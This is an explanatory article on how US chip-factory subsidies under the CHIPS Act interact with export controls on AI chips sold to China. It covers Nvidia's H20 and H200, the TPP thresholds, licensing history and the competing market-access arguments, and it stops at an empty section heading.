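# Making AI Chips at Home and Limiting Their Sale to China: How Factory Subsidies and Export Controls Interact

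## Who makes AI chips, and what has the United States done about making and selling them?

No country makes AI chips alone. The United States pays companies to build chip factories domestically and restricts the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Both policies took their present form in 2022, when Congress passed the subsidies in the summer and the Commerce Department announced the restrictions in October.

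An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of calculations at once, which is what training an AI model and running it for users both require. The leading designer is Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Nvidia started in 1993 with graphics chips for computer games and turned towards AI after 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips to build a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph.

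### From a design in California to a data centre

Much of the later argument over China concerns the H200, a chip Nvidia released in 2024. Nvidia designs the H200 but is a fabless company, meaning it owns no fabs, the factories that produce chips on silicon wafers. It sends its designs to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips for others. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan on what the industry calls a 4-nanometre process. The number once described the size of features on the chip but is now a label for a generation of technology, and a smaller number implies a more powerful chip.

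The United States led the world in chip manufacturing through the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (Sutter, Sargent and Singh, 2023). Production then became concentrated in East Asia, where governments subsidised fabs and running costs were lower. Fabs also became so expensive and complex that some American firms stopped manufacturing chips and only designed them. By 2023 the United States relied primarily on Taiwan for the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and on South Korea for the most advanced memory chips.

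The fabs in turn depend on machines from elsewhere. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography tools, which print circuit patterns onto the wafer with light. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States supply other chipmaking equipment. This dependence is one reason American export rules can apply to factories overseas.

TSMC's fab turns out the H200's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The die is of little use without memory that can keep up with it, so six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and feed it data. Most HBM comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. The memory makes a real difference to what the chip can do. Nvidia's older H100 has the same logic die with five stacks of less advanced HBM, and the H200 is better at running AI models for that reason alone, as IFP's *Should the US Sell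 Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. (IFP is a Washington think tank that opposed selling the H200 to China.)

A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins the die and the memory stacks into one component. TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia, also in Taiwan. Manufacturers have struggled to keep up with demand for fabrication, memory and packaging. According to IFP, the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use much of the same capacity at all three steps, so when supply is tight, making more of one means making fewer of the other.

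Finished chips go into servers in data centres, and most of the largest data centres are in the United States. The largest in operation in December 2025 was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the AI company xAI. It held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Five large technology companies together invested more than $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that total to grow by another 75 percent in 2026.

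### The CHIPS Act

An H200 in Memphis therefore has an American designer and owner, but it was made almost entirely in East Asia. Congress wanted more of that work done in the United States. It authorised factory subsidies in a defence bill for 2021 but did not fund them until the CHIPS Act, which President Joe Biden signed on 9 August 2022.

The act provides $52.7 billion over fiscal years 2022 to 2027. Of this, $39 billion is for subsidies to companies that build, expand or equip chip factories in the United States. Foreign companies such as TSMC can also apply. Most of the rest pays for research, including a national semiconductor technology centre and a programme on advanced packaging. Smaller funds support defence needs, training and cooperation with other countries. The act also created a tax credit for companies that invest in chip factories. The credit is separate from the $52.7 billion,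 and a company can receive both the credit and a subsidy.

Sutter and colleagues call this sum large by American standards but small beside what other governments have spent over the years. They put the Chinese government's outlays on chips at an estimated $322 billion, although that total includes funds that Beijing had announced or was reportedly planning, as well as money already spent. In South Korea, a 2021 industry survey of 153 companies found plans to invest $450 billion by 2030. That figure is mostly the companies' own money, so it is a better guide to the cost of building an advanced chip industry than to the amount a government must contribute.

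### Licences, BIS and the Entity List

The United States restricts sales through export controls, rules that forbid sending certain goods abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. The seller applies for a licence for a particular export, and BIS decides whether to grant it. The departments of Defense, State and Energy also take part in the decision.

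The outcome of a licence application depends largely on the review policy that BIS announces. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS will refuse nearly all applications, under a "presumption of approval" it will grant most, and under "case-by-case review" it commits to neither outcome. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave an example from the rules of October 2023. An application to ship Nvidia's H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, would probably fail, while an application to ship the same chip to a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud would probably succeed. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods. It did so in January 2026, when it moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

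An older tool is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organisations that it believes act, or could act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Sellers need a licence to send them listed goods. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that now also designs China's leading AI chips, has been on the list since 2019. SMIC, China's leading foundry, is also on it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) describes how companies can get around the list by restructuring or buying through others, because it covers only the organisations it names. When Huawei sold its Honor business in 2020 and reportedly moved research teams and technology into it, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor could deal with American suppliers again.

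The controls of 7 October 2022 instead covered whole classes of goods for all of China. One part dealt with advanced chips and the computers that contain them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it barred any AI chip equal to or better than Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. The other part dealt with chipmaking equipment, to keep China from making the same chips itself. Because the H200 and its predecessors come from Taiwan, the controls also needed the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology.

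The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasons for the controls a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wanted to keep China from using advanced computing, and AI models trained with it, to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. Companies complained that BIS had given them too little consultation and too little time. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment the rule was meant to deny them.

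### How the rules measure a chip

A rule that covers "advanced" chips needs a number to say which chips those are. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) defines it as:

**TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length**

Most of an AI chip's work consists of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The score includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The speed on a manufacturer's datasheet usually includes this doubling already, so multiplying that speed by the bit length gives the score. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process.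 If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

The H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. That is 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = **15,832**

At 8 bits, the H200 runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, but the bit length is half as long, so the score stays the same.

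The H20 is a slower relative that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, listed it at 148 trillion operations per second, a figure that was still a rumour at the time. If that is a 16-bit speed, as the later published figure of 296 trillion suggests (the same chip at 8 bits), the sum is:

2 × 74 × 16 = **2,368**

Under the rules of October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and a lower band of controls begins at 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below that lower band, and its TPP is 32 points under the threshold.

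The H20 also had to stay below a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. BIS added this measure because it worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the controls if its performance density reaches 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so it needed a die larger than 740 square millimetres to stay below the limit, and its die was large enough. When the US government decided in April 2025 to control the H20 after all, it had to impose a separate licence requirement.

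The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a ratio of 13 because it uses a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200. That is twice the chip's ordinary 8-bit speed and assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, so 6.7 is the right ratio for comparing the two chips under the export rules.

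TPP is a less reliable guide to what a buyer can do with the two chips. Training a model depends mostly on processing speed, which TPP measures. Running a model usually depends more on how quickly memory can deliver data, which TPP leaves out. Nvidia gave the H20 fewer processing cores but kept its memory fast, so the two chips are probably much closer than 6.7 to 1 for running models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since taken memory into account. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for the H200, applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, falls just under both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

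### The sequence since 2022

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design around the rules. The 2022 controls also limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia slowed the links between its chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS brought both chips under the controls in 2023 by replacing the link-speed test with one for performance density. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, except the last, which comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

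| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Enacted the CHIPS Act |
| October 2022 | Began controlling exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the chip thresholds, catching the A800 and H800, and extended the controls to more countries |
| December 2024 | Added controls on HBM and more chipmaking equipment, and put 140 organisations on the Entity List |
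| April to August 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 and at first refused it, then approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Began licensing the H200 for China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips bound for data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of remote access |

The table omits the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 because the government never applied it. In its last days in office, the Biden administration proposed to sort all countries into three groups. The closest partners would have free access to AI chips, most other countries would face limits on quantity, and China, Russia and North Korea would face a presumption of denial. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026 in the same document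 that introduced the controls on remote access.

As of early December 2026, BIS will consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips still cannot be sold there. In November 2025 the bureau reportedly refused a licence even for the B30, a less powerful Blackwell version that Nvidia had made for China.

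## Why would a government pay for chip factories and still limit who may buy the chips?

In July 2023, Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, argued that the two policies work against each other. He said China took 25 to 30 percent of semiconductor exports, and that with that much less market, "I need to build less factories". Intel, an American company that designs chips and makes them in its own fabs, had a stake in both policies and had filed its first application for CHIPS Act money two days earlier. In the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *Semiconductors and National Security* (2023), Gelsinger also said that Intel would spend $30 billion on a new site in Ohio before the site earned anything, and that building in the United States cost 30 to 40 percent more than in Asia.

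American chipmakers' trade body took the same line that week. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023), it called continued access to China important to avoid undermining the CHIPS Act. Their argument has four steps:

1. Congress pays for fabs because it wants a strong chip industry.
2. A chip industry needs scale to be strong. Companies spend heavily on fabs and designs before they sell a single chip, so they have to spread those costs over as many sales as possible.
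3. Export limits take away customers and so reduce scale.
4. The limits therefore undo part of what the subsidies pay for.

Few people dispute that scale matters, but it is less clear how many customers the limits take away. Gelsinger's figure of 25 to 30 percent covers chips of every kind, while the controls of October 2022 apply to the most powerful ones. Steinfeld points out in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that the controls on chip technology leave out older designs, known as legacy chips, which go into most weapons as well as everyday products. But the Entity List can block sales of ordinary chips too. Gelsinger complained that it had grown to more than 1,000 companies, many of which he thought had nothing to do with national security.

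The argument also treats a strong industry as the only thing Congress was paying for.

### Where chips are made and who uses them

According to *After the CHIPS Act* (Kannan and Feldgoise, 2022), the law had three aims: to protect the supply of chips from shocks abroad, to make American industry more competitive while creating jobs, and to reduce the risk of sabotage during manufacturing. Supply was a concern because few places make the best chips. In 2022, Taiwan had 67 percent of the world's capacity to make logic chips at 5 nanometres or below, South Korea had 31 percent, and the United States had none.

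Taiwan lies in an earthquake zone, and China's military drills suggest it is developing the ability to blockade the island. Losing Taiwan's chip supply would hurt the American armed forces as well as the economy. A Javelin, the anti-tank weapon that the United States sent to Ukraine, needs at least 250 chips. At the start of the war, Ukraine was asking for hundreds of Javelins a day, and American manufacturers struggled to find enough chips to build them.

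Steinfeld compares the subsidies to an insurance policy, since they cost money every year and pay off fully only if something goes wrong in Taiwan. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that the government has to pay in advance because advanced fabs take too long to build once a crisis has begun. Scissors (2025), in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, finds the case weaker for simpler chips. The armed forces use more of those, but companies could add capacity for them more easily.

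An American fab can provide this insurance without selling any chips to China. To stay in business until the crisis comes, it needs customers, but they can be anywhere.

Export controls deal with who uses a chip, wherever it comes from. BIS justified them by citing military and surveillance uses, but they also cover sales to commercial buyers because American officials doubt that a chip sold to a Chinese company will stay in civilian hands. Steinfeld quotes a 2020 State Department paper that described a Chinese policy of removing the barriers between civilian research, commercial companies and the military.

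The wider aim is to slow China's AI development. Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, explains in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a model's abilities depend heavily on how much computing goes into training it, so a country with fewer good chips will tend to have weaker models. Anthropic cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that American developers were increasing the computing they used for training fivefold each year, and Chinese developers threefold. Over three years, those rates would widen the American lead by a factor of 4.6. Anthropic attributed the slower Chinese growth to the export controls, but the slowdown began in late 2021, almost a year before the controls of October 2022, so something else must have started it.

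Both policies are based on the premise that relying on another country for chips is a weakness. The United States subsidises fabs to reduce its own reliance on Taiwan, and it restricts exports to take advantage of China's reliance on American technology. Kannan saw a difficulty with this premise in ChinaTalk's interview *CHIPS Act*. "If dependence is vulnerability, that's a problem with no limiting principle," he said, because a government could go on reducing its dependence until the country made everything itself. China can apply the same reasoning to its purchases from Nvidia.

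### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, presented the subsidies and the controls as parts of one strategy on 16 September 2022, between the signing of the CHIPS Act and the announcement of the October controls. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (Sullivan, 2022) describes four parts of the strategy: investing in technology, attracting talented people, protecting American advantages and working with allies. The CHIPS Act was part of the investment, while protection included export controls and the act's guardrails, which limit what subsidised companies may do in China.

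Sullivan also announced a change from what he called a "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

Under a sliding scale, the limit on exports rises as American chips improve, so each new generation frees an older one for sale and China stays roughly the same distance behind. If the limit is fixed, each new generation widens the gap. Anthropic cited a forecast that by 2027 developers confined to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. Nvidia's losses would also grow under a fixed limit, because each new product would be further above it. Steinfeld expected that Chinese companies might eventually be able to match anything Nvidia could still sell in China.

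Sullivan was encouraged by the restrictions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine, which he said had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an opponent's forces over time as well as prevent transfers of technology. Steinfeld draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same war, noting that Russia's armed forces kept fighting at a high level with little access to advanced chips. Both observations can be true, since most current weapons use older chips. The case for controlling AI chips depends more on how AI may help armies in the future than on which chips are in their missiles now.

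The Trump administration has since moved partway back toward the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. It has considered allowing sales of the H200 to China while refusing to allow sales of Blackwell chips.

### Offensive and defensive policy

The terms usually used to describe the two policies together are slightly older than the policies. In April 2022, in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, divided American technology policy towards China into "offensive" measures, which build up American strength, and "defensive" ones, which restrict what China can get. Bateman (2022) argued that investment should come first because the United States has far more influence over its own technology than over China's. But investment is slow to produce results, so he thought restrictions could give it time to work.

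Export controls take effect faster than factory subsidies. Steinfeld reports that American suppliers stopped installing equipment in Chinese factories and withdrew their workers within days of the October 2022 rule, while a new fab takes years to build. By Bateman's reasoning, the policies complement each other because the restrictions hold China back while the subsidised factories are being built.

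But Bateman wanted restrictions to play a secondary role, and to apply where China seemed close to gaining a unique and lasting advantage. In 2022, China was well behind in advanced chips. He also considered keeping a military edge a legitimate aim, which could justify some controls on chips. But seeking "as large of a lead as possible" goes further than buying time.

Gelsinger's argument also leaves out the harm a sale may do to people other than the buyer and seller. A chip company compares a chip's price with the cost of making it, but if the buyer uses the chip to help the Chinese military, the American armed forces and taxpayers bear the consequences. If a sale earned a company $1 billion in profit but forced the country to spend an extra $3 billion on defence, the country would be $2 billion worse off. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, made this point to chip executives in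 December 2023, in a remark Steinfeld quotes: "protecting our national security matters more than short-term revenue."

Senators of both parties argued that the country should come before profit when they questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026 about the smuggling of its chips into China. "Profit will never come before patriotism," said Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk, and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

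Huang (2026) argues in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the country is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. If he is right, a sale abroad can also bring a security benefit that does not appear in Nvidia's accounts. The mismatch between private profit and public cost is therefore a good reason for the government to make the decision, but it does not show which decision is right. Huang also accepts some priority for American buyers, saying that the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

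### Can the two policies defeat their own aims?

Steinfeld, a law student at New York University writing in 2025, takes the government's aims as given and argues that the two policies together could defeat them. The controls burden American companies in chip design, their strongest area. Lower sales could leave those companies with less to spend on research, and Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips have more reason to develop their own. If China eventually needs nothing from the United States, the controls will no longer constrain it.

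Much of Steinfeld's argument is a warning about what may happen. Steinfeld acknowledges that the controls had significantly damaged Chinese chipmakers and that American chip sales to China had kept rising in recent years. That evidence is enough to show a risk, but it does not support Steinfeld's stronger claim that American policy is already "in many ways actively counterproductive".

Steinfeld also suggests that the subsidies partly compensate American companies for the controls. This cannot have been the original purpose, at least for AI chips, because Congress authorised the subsidies before it was clear that such controls would exist. They could still help compensate a company like Intel, which builds fabs in the United States and sells chips in China. They do much less for Nvidia, which has no fabs and gains only indirectly, if a subsidised foundry makes its chips. Steinfeld recognises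 this mismatch and recommends that the government pay more attention to how American companies will fund design and research as they lose access to China.

### The comparison with arms

Governments have long subsidised arms manufacturers while deciding who may buy their weapons. The United States pays to develop fighter aircraft, buys most of them and decides which foreign governments may buy the rest. Congress has barred exports of the F-22 since the 1990s, even to close allies. Export limits reduce the scale of arms production, as they do with chips, and governments accept the higher costs that result.

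Governments can limit exports of military aircraft because they are the main customers. If a manufacturer loses a foreign order, its own government can buy more aircraft or pay more for each one. But chipmakers depend on commercial buyers. Bradford, Li and Waxman note in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that civilian products now use more advanced chips than military equipment does, which reverses the pattern of many earlier technologies. The latest iPhone might contain 3-nanometre chips, while the latest American stealth fighter still uses systems with 90-nanometre chips from about twenty years ago.

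Military orders alone would therefore not keep an advanced fab busy. Scissors similarly argues that a government supporting complex components for defence reasons has to include the civilian market, or there will not be enough demand. The arms trade is thus a fair precedent for subsidising an industry and restricting its exports, but the government cannot replace lost customers for AI chips as easily as it can for fighter aircraft, so other commercial buyers have to replace them.

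### When the policies really conflict

Whether they can depends on the state of the market. Three conditions make the conflict worse:

| Condition | If it is false | If it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs have idle capacity | Another customer takes the place of the Chinese buyer, and output stays the same | Equipment stands unused, and each remaining chip costs more to make |
| China is a large share of demand | The industry can absorb the loss | The loss may outweigh the subsidies, and companies build fewer fabs |
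| Rival suppliers can step in | The Chinese buyer goes without, as the government intended | The rival earns the money and the Chinese buyer still gets its chips |

The first two conditions determine how much business the industry loses. A rough way to estimate it is:

**Share of sales lost = China's share of sales × the part the controls block × the part no other customer replaces**

Gelsinger's warning in effect sets the last two terms at 100 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that China accounts for 25 percent of a company's sales, the controls block a fifth of those, and other customers buy half of the blocked chips. The company then loses 2.5 percent of its sales, compared with 25 percent if both terms were 100 percent, even though the Chinese market is the same size in both cases.

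Little of the capacity for making AI chips is idle in 2026. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply". A month later, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and other AI chipmakers were still short of both advanced fabrication and packaging. The H200 and Blackwell chips use much of the same capacity, so not making an H200 for China frees capacity for Nvidia to make a chip for someone else.

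Gelsinger's objection was about factories that companies had yet to build, so a full order book is only a partial answer. Companies plan factories years ahead and have to guess what demand will be. If spending on AI data centres fell sharply, TSMC could have spare capacity, and the same controls would cost the industry more.

China's share of demand also varies by product. Steinfeld puts China's share of Intel's revenue at a quarter, across all its chips. Nvidia has very large customers outside China, the technology companies building American data centres.

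Rivals threaten some parts of the industry more than others. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Only about 20 percent of the chips made for Huawei's previous model, the 910B, were free of defects. Other foreign companies cannot easily replace US suppliers either, because the foreign direct product rule can apply to their chips too.

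American makers of chipmaking equipment have had strong competitors in the Netherlands and Japan from the start. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023, months after the United States, and a Japanese official described Japan's as "a checklist, not a ban list". If allied governments enforce their rules less strictly than the United States does, an American company could lose a sale to a foreign competitor while China still gets a similar machine. American AI chip companies could face similar competition if the controls last long enough, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead.

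## Would American chipmakers be stronger if they could compete in China?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that American chipmakers would be stronger if they could compete in China. The market-access argument, that American companies should be free to sell there, combines four claims: Chinese sales pay for research into the next generation of chips, larger volumes lower the cost of each chip, a rival will make any sale an American company refuses, and buying American chips keeps Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Whether the last claim is true depends on how China responds.

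### The case for selling

Huang argued to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that, within the limits on sales that he accepted national security requires, "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win". He had complained on a 2025 earnings call that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

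Two days later, at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on export controls, Huang made a narrower argument in writing. He left out the claim that sales in China fund research and added that "the U.S. government sets policy" whatever the outcome.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive technology companies. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that each generation of chips costs so much to develop that companies need worldwide sales to pay for the next one. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* adds that the market leader spreads its costs over the most chips, so it has more to reinvest, which helps it stay in the lead. On this view, a sale in China helps an American company pay for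 its next chips and takes a customer away from a Chinese chipmaker that is trying to grow.

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, raises the same concern about research money. It adds that American firms that do less business in China are reportedly less able to follow what the Chinese industry is doing. The paper still supports withholding the most advanced technology from China, and it calls for the government to spend much more on research and on training engineers. If export controls do drain money from research, that can be a reason for larger subsidies as well as for freer trade.

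### Do Chinese sales pay for research?

Whether lost sales reduce research depends on whether someone else will buy the chips. Suppose a company has sales of $10 billion a year and spends 19 percent of that on research, close to the recent average share for American chip companies. Its research budget is $1.9 billion. Export controls then block a tenth of its sales.

If the company has **spare capacity**, it was already serving everyone who wanted its chips, so no one replaces the Chinese buyers and its sales fall to $9 billion. At 19 percent of sales, its research budget falls by $190 million a year, to $1.71 billion. The company could keep spending $1.9 billion, but research would then take up 21 percent of its sales and its profits would fall.

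If the company has more buyers than chips, it sells the chips China would have bought to other customers. Its sales stay at $10 billion and its research budget at $1.9 billion. Even if the new customers pay 5 percent less than the Chinese ones would have, sales fall by only $50 million and the research budget by $9.5 million.

Nvidia's recent accounts look much more like the second case. The figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, which sorts revenue by where each customer is headquartered. They cover all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips, and can include chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

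| Financial year ending in January | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

In the last of those years, Nvidia's Chinese revenue fell by $5.4 billion while its total revenue rose by $85.4 billion. For the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales of Hopper chips to China made up $2.4 billion of that, or about 2 percent, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

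Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping those chips, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The company still expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, with none from AI chips for Chinese data centres (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). That quarter has an extra week, but the forecast implies growth even after adjusting for that.

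Nvidia also does not seem short of money for research. Its operating expenses, which include all its research spending, came to $9.2 billion in the October quarter, or 8 percent of revenue. In the same quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. It could have lost all its Hopper sales to China without having to cancel any projects.

A closed Chinese market could still reduce research in another way. Even a company with plenty of cash decides what to develop by estimating what each product will earn, and some projects might be worthwhile only with Chinese customers. This effect would be hard to see in a company's accounts, and it is probably small for Nvidia's main products, which have very large markets elsewhere. Intel is more exposed because it depends more on China and has to pay for fabs as well as research.

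### The H20 charge

The controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in 2025. When the government required a licence for the H20 that April, Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of the chips for China. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, according to Alpha Spread's summary of the earnings call.

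Chips already made for one market are harder to redirect than factory capacity. Customers who could buy Nvidia's faster chips had less reason to want the H20. Still, in the next quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge (Nvidia 2025).

ITIF complained that the government was penalising Nvidia for a product designed to comply with the rules. That is a good argument for predictable rules but a weaker one for looser rules. If the government had banned the H20 before Nvidia placed its orders, the company would have lost the sales but avoided most of the $4.5 billion charge.

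### How a shortage changes the argument

During the current chip shortage, another Chinese customer lengthens the queue without increasing output, and making an H200 for China can displace a better chip for someone else.

Nvidia might still profit from having Chinese customers, because more competition for the same chips would let it charge more. But much of that profit would come from American companies building data centres, which would pay higher prices or wait longer for chips. Chinese sales could therefore strengthen Nvidia while weakening other parts of the American AI industry. The argument that helping American chipmakers helps the country is stronger when there are enough chips for everyone.

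Supply can also grow. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, secwatch.observer reports. If reliable Chinese orders persuaded TSMC and the memory makers to build extra factories, the world's chip output would eventually rise. The shortage is therefore a strong objection to the market-access argument for the next year or two, but a weaker one for decisions about factories that will open in 2030.

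### The cost of an idle fab

The claim that scale lowers costs is easiest to see in a fab. Most of a fab's costs are fixed: the building and the machines cost the same whether the fab is full or half empty. The fixed cost of each wafer is:

**Fixed cost per wafer = yearly fixed cost ÷ (yearly capacity × share of capacity in use)**

Suppose an imaginary fab has fixed costs of $4 billion a year and can process 400,000 wafers.

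| Share of capacity in use | Wafers a year | Fixed cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400,000 | $10,000 |
| 90% | 360,000 | $11,111 |
| 80% | 320,000 | $12,500 |
| 60% | 240,000 | $16,667 |

If a chipmaker loses a tenth of its orders, the fixed cost of each remaining wafer rises by 11 percent. If it loses four tenths, the increase is 67 percent, which few companies could pass on to their customers.

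The fab's owner bears this cost first. For Nvidia's chips, that owner is TSMC, which has had no trouble filling its advanced fabs. Nvidia has its own fixed costs, mainly for designing chips and writing the software that runs on them, but it has been spreading them over rapidly growing sales, with little contribution from China.

A new American fab is in a weaker position because it starts with no output, and its owner has to find customers while already paying for the machines. The scale argument is therefore most relevant to the factories that the CHIPS Act subsidises. But an order for chips for a data centre in Texas lowers the cost of a wafer as much as an order for chips for Shanghai.

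### What happened to companies that lost Chinese customers

Nvidia is unusual, so its success reveals little about the many smaller companies that export controls affect. The most careful evidence on these companies comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The paper studStudies what happened to American companies when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists.

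The researchers used a commercial database of suppliers and customers to identify the American suppliers of 732 listed Chinese organisations. They compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. If a trade war or a weak year for electronics hurt both groups equally, the comparison would remove that effect. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after it.

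| Outcome for the affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, in the 20 days after a listing | Down 2.5% |
| Market value | Down $857 million for the average supplier |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average level |
| Number of employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The 156 suppliers in the share-price analysis lost a combined total of about $130 billion in market value. This is an estimate of how much less investors thought the companies were worth, based on all their future profits, not a loss of sales in one year. It may also include investors' fears of further controls.

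The suppliers cut off more companies than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than before and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared these customers would resell goods to listed companies or would soon be listed. The suppliers did not make up for the loss by finding more customers in the United States or allied countries, even after three years.

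These results support the market-access argument more than Nvidia's accounts do. The affected suppliers resemble the version of the imaginary company above that has spare capacity. But the study tests the claim about research only indirectly, because it did not measure research spending. Lower profits make research cuts plausible, although investment in buildings and equipment held up.

The study also describes a different market from the one for AI chips in 2026. Its company accounts end in 2022, before the AI boom created the present shortage, and most of the affected suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery. A company that makes radio components for Huawei's phone networks may have no other customer as large. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* also concludes that companies affected by the controls are not finding new buyers, but it relies on the 2024 version of the same paper, so it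 adds little independent evidence.

### A forecast from 2020

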